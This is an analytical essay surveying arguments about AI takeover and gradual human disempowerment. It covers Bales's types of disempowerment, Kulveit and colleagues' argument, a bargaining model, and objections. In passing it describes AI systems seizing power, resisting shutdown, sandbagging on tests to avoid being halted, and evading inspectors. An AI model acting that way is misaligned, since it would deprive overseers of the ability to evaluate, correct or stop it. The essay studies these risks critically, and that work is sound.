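In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) questions the common assumption that people will become powerless if AI systems become powerful. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. Bales points out that this is power *to* do things, not power *over* others. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, but her patients also gain years in which to do what they want. It is therefore a mistake to infer that people will lose power simply because AI systems gain it.

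Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". In domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. Pettit would also count power they never use. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they cannot get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One can happen without the others. For example, Bales imagines AI systems that spread across the galaxy and leave most of the Earth's resources to people. These people live well and take orders from nobody, but they have no say in most of what civilisation does.

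Bales finds two routes from powerful AI to these outcomes. An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. The system would have to be strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance, and he is unsure whether AI will ever be at that level. Even then, trade might serve the system better than force, since people would fight back, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

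On the other route, AI systems take resources that people need, or make the world less suitable for people, even if their goals require nothing from people. How much people lose depends on how much those goals require. A system whose goal is to give good advice on one share purchase in the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible can always use more. Bales thinks the arguments that AI systems will have such unlimited goals are speculative, and he leaves the question open.

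### An argument that needs no attack

Bales deliberately set aside cases in which nobody seizes power. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors made such a case their subject. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, consent and participation.
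2. AI systems will increasingly be able to replace people in these roles.
3. Competition will push firms and governments to make the replacement.
4. Institutions that need people less will respond to them less.
5. A loss of influence in one area will cause losses in others, until people can no longer reverse the process.

The first premise applies Emerson's rule to whole institutions. Suppose a government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from wage taxes and 30 per cent from company taxes. A general strike would threaten at least 70 per cent of its revenue. If AI later does most of the work and wage taxes bring in only 10 per cent, the same strike would threaten about 10 per cent, as long as the machines kept running. Workers would still have the right to strike, but they could achieve less with it.

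People could also lose control of their culture. Until now, a set of beliefs that stopped its followers from working or raising children has tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such beliefs even if the believers fared badly. In politics, elected representatives could still pass the laws while AI systems advised them on what to pass, drafted the text and applied it.

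These changes could reinforce one another. Suppose a firm replaces half its staff with AI and spends some of the savings on a campaign against a law that requires a human to approve every loan. AI-written articles persuade many voters that human approval is slow and unfair. Parliament repeals the law and banks dismiss their loan officers, leaving more money for the next campaign. No single decision hands control to machines, and several might look sensible.

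Whether the process would continue until people had no influence left depends on how strong these effects are. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence, and every point they lose costs them another half-point elsewhere. The losses of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on would never total more than 20. If every lost point cost them at least one more, the losses would continue until they had no influence left. The argument includes no estimate of this further loss per point, which is a serious gap. A critic in the forum essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument is too abstract to show how strong the pressures to harm people would be.

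### How much an indifferent AI would leave to people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes part of the argument precise with a bargaining model. People and an AI system divide a fixed stock of resources, all of which people had before. AI also makes people's resources more productive. If it makes them five times as productive, people can live as well as before on a fifth of the stock.

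Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without help from people. An AI that gives no weight to people's welfare gains at most 1 − θ from their cooperation, so it will leave them no more than that share of the resources. It might leave them more if they could damage it when bargaining failed, for instance by cutting off its electricity. The table assumes that people need 20 per cent of the resources to be as well off as before, and that this is enough to keep them working.

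| Fraction of its output the AI can produce alone (θ) | Most it would leave to people | Most it would leave if they could also destroy 15 per cent of its output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | Nothing | 15% |

At 0.9, people fall below the 20 per cent they need unless they can do damage, and at 1 they fall below it even if they can. The ability to do damage also matters less as the AI becomes more productive, because destroying 15 units of output removes 15 per cent of 100 units but only 1.5 per cent of 1,000.

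These are the largest shares the AI would accept, and people may get much less. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have without a deal, which could be worse than life before AI, for example if the AI could outbid them for land and energy. If AI systems competed for people's help, people's share would rise, but not above 1 − θ. Competition among people lowers their share, and if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets no more than it would have without a deal.

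Mohseni accepts that economic growth makes people cheaper to satisfy, but argues that an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them still has no reason to pay even a cost it would hardly notice. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though the country was growing richer.

In the model, Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will come to need people less, and acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on people need not end. People could also do well if the AI cared enough about them, or if it left what they already had alone.

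Even AI systems that care about people might lose out to systems that don't. Suppose the caring systems leave people 20 per cent of their resources, while the uncaring ones keep everything and grow faster. Inspectors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate 30 per cent of their resources. The expected loss is 0.5 × 30 = 15 per cent, less than the 20 per cent that caring systems give up, so the uncaring ones spread. If the inspectors confiscated 60 per cent, the expected loss would be 30 per cent and the uncaring systems would die out. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which people repair and restart only the AI systems that treat them well. That safeguard works only while AI systems still need people to restore them.

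### Owners, voters and soldiers

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people could lose their jobs to AI systems and still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. It sees a likelier danger in a few people gaining nearly all the power. Its rough guess is that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to systems that do what their makers intended. It also argues that a few dozen leaders of states and AI companies, warned by honest AI advisers, ought to be able to agree not to give up their own power.

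Leaders might not agree to limit how much control they hand to AI systems, because each could gain by handing over more than the others. A ruler might knowingly agree to let AI systems take over after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then. Rivals who refused similar bargains could fall behind. People can also lose control of what they legally own. An heir who cannot understand her accounts, and whose only advice comes from the system that manages her money, still has the legal right to dismiss it but may not know when she should.

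The objection about ownership is convincing against the claim that everyone will lose power, but it does not apply to people who own nothing. A worker without savings loses bargaining power whether an AI system or a billionaire controls the machines. If a billionaire does, the worker may also be subject to another person's will.

Governments could tax the owners and share out the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys ways to do this, up to the point where AI does all essential work. Kulveit objects in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that people keep expecting some other institution to solve the problem. They expect the state to fix the economy, then expect democratic culture to fix the state, although all three may be coming to need people less. He is right that one cannot assume the other institution will be unaffected. But institutions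 can fail at different speeds, and one that still works may repair another.

States that live on oil money offer some evidence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states neglect their citizens because they do not need income from their citizens' labour, and that states funded by taxes on AI would do the same. It goes too far in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are fairly rich monarchies that spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political say, which is closer to Bales's disenfranchisement than to incapacitation. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives the counterexample of Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its economy still needs Norwegian workers, so it cannot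 show what happens when a state needs hardly any of its citizens' labour.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But these powers may lose much of their effect even if people keep them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes officials who treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time they do, people get less practice at judging, so bypassing them again looks more reasonable. An AI system that chooses which options reach a minister has the same advantage as the committee chairs described earlier, even if the minister makes every final decision.

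People's control of armed force is a stronger safeguard, but only while armies consist of people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators with AI systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper. A government with such an army would come close to the exception Arendt described, a ruler with robot soldiers who needs nobody's support.

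People can also switch systems off, as Anthropic did with its two models. This becomes harder as more depends on the system. A city that relies on one AI system to run its hospitals, payments and power grid could hurt its residents badly by shutting it down. Mohseni adds that if people threaten to halt any AI that becomes too capable, every capable AI that values continuing to run has a reason to do badly in tests, even if it means no harm.

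### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues are unrealistic in describing a process that people do little to stop. He thinks their argument includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process down, such as protest. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters more recently went on strike for protection against AI. Jedlička expects highly skilled workers who lose their jobs to organise better than the machine-breakers did. The European Union's stronger labour protections might also help it absorb shocks that would cause a crisis elsewhere.

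He also points out that if enough people believe AI will make them powerless, they may restrict it before it can. He uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of social upheaval, which people's expectations about AI cause before the technology arrives.

Jedlička is right that a realistic forecast should include resistance, and in the earlier calculation it could determine whether the loss stops. If protest reduced the further loss caused by each lost point from half a point to a fifth, the total loss would fall from 20 points to 12.5. But his examples do not show that resistance succeeds. The effect of the machine-breakers was mostly short-lived. Screenwriters can put pressure on studios only while studios need scripts from people, so resistance is likely to work better early on. Jedlička also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before people revolted,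 and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power.

### What evidence would settle it

Each part of the argument makes claims that researchers could test.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Governments respond less to citizens as taxes on wages bring in less | Governments stay responsive after most of their income comes from elsewhere |
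| AI can replace people | AI systems build and maintain chips, data centres and power stations without human help | New jobs keep appearing that only people can do |
| People lose influence as institutions need them less | Votes, strikes and appeals change fewer decisions | Votes, strikes and appeals still change what AI systems do |
| The losses spread and become permanent | Falling incomes weaken unions and parties, which then fail to recover | Protest restores jobs or legal protections |

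Labour's share of national income and employment figures are poor evidence for or against these claims. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in twelve industrialised economies a technology that lowered labour's share would raise wages, so a falling share does not necessarily mean that workers are poorer. Even if they were richer, they might have less bargaining power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. If those teams win business while their work reflects human values less and less, people could lose influence while they still have jobs.

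Figures on how many firms and government offices use AI have a similar weakness. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that they do not separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. If every programmer uses AI to write code, it may simply help them build what they want. Suppose two housing offices both use AI for 90 per cent of their decisions. Staff in the first reject 8 per cent of the AI's recommendations and can explain why, while staff in the second approve everything within seconds. Applicants to the second office have much less chance of persuading a person. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* therefore recommends tests of whether AI systems reduce the number of people who can influence a decision, or whether the systems control which options reach those people.

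It is also uncertain how well institutions serve people today. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions serve people well enough to notice and correct their own mistakes. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less influence to lose, but they are also less likely to stop losing it in time.

### What counts as losing control

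A safety test that checks only for attacks or physical harm would find nothing wrong in the loan example, because no AI system disobeys or hurts anyone. But a test that counts every influence as a loss of control would be useless, because it would also count a bus timetable app that affects when thousands of people leave home, even though most of them welcome its influence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a better test. It counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. Bus passengers meet neither condition, because they can ignore the app. A public that delegates loan decisions to AI has not lost control either, even if it rarely intervenes, as long as it can still understand the results, change the rules and hire people again.

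Losing bargaining power is also different from being under another's will. Suppose AI systems grow all the food people buy, and a farmer can no longer sell her crops. She has lost her bargaining power, but if she keeps her land and can live on what she grows, she may not have to obey anyone. If the systems' owners then buy the local water supply and will sell to her only if she votes as they ask, she is under their will, even though they have used no force. If AI systems instead buy the water for their own use and make no demands of her, she may lose the farm without being under anyone's will.
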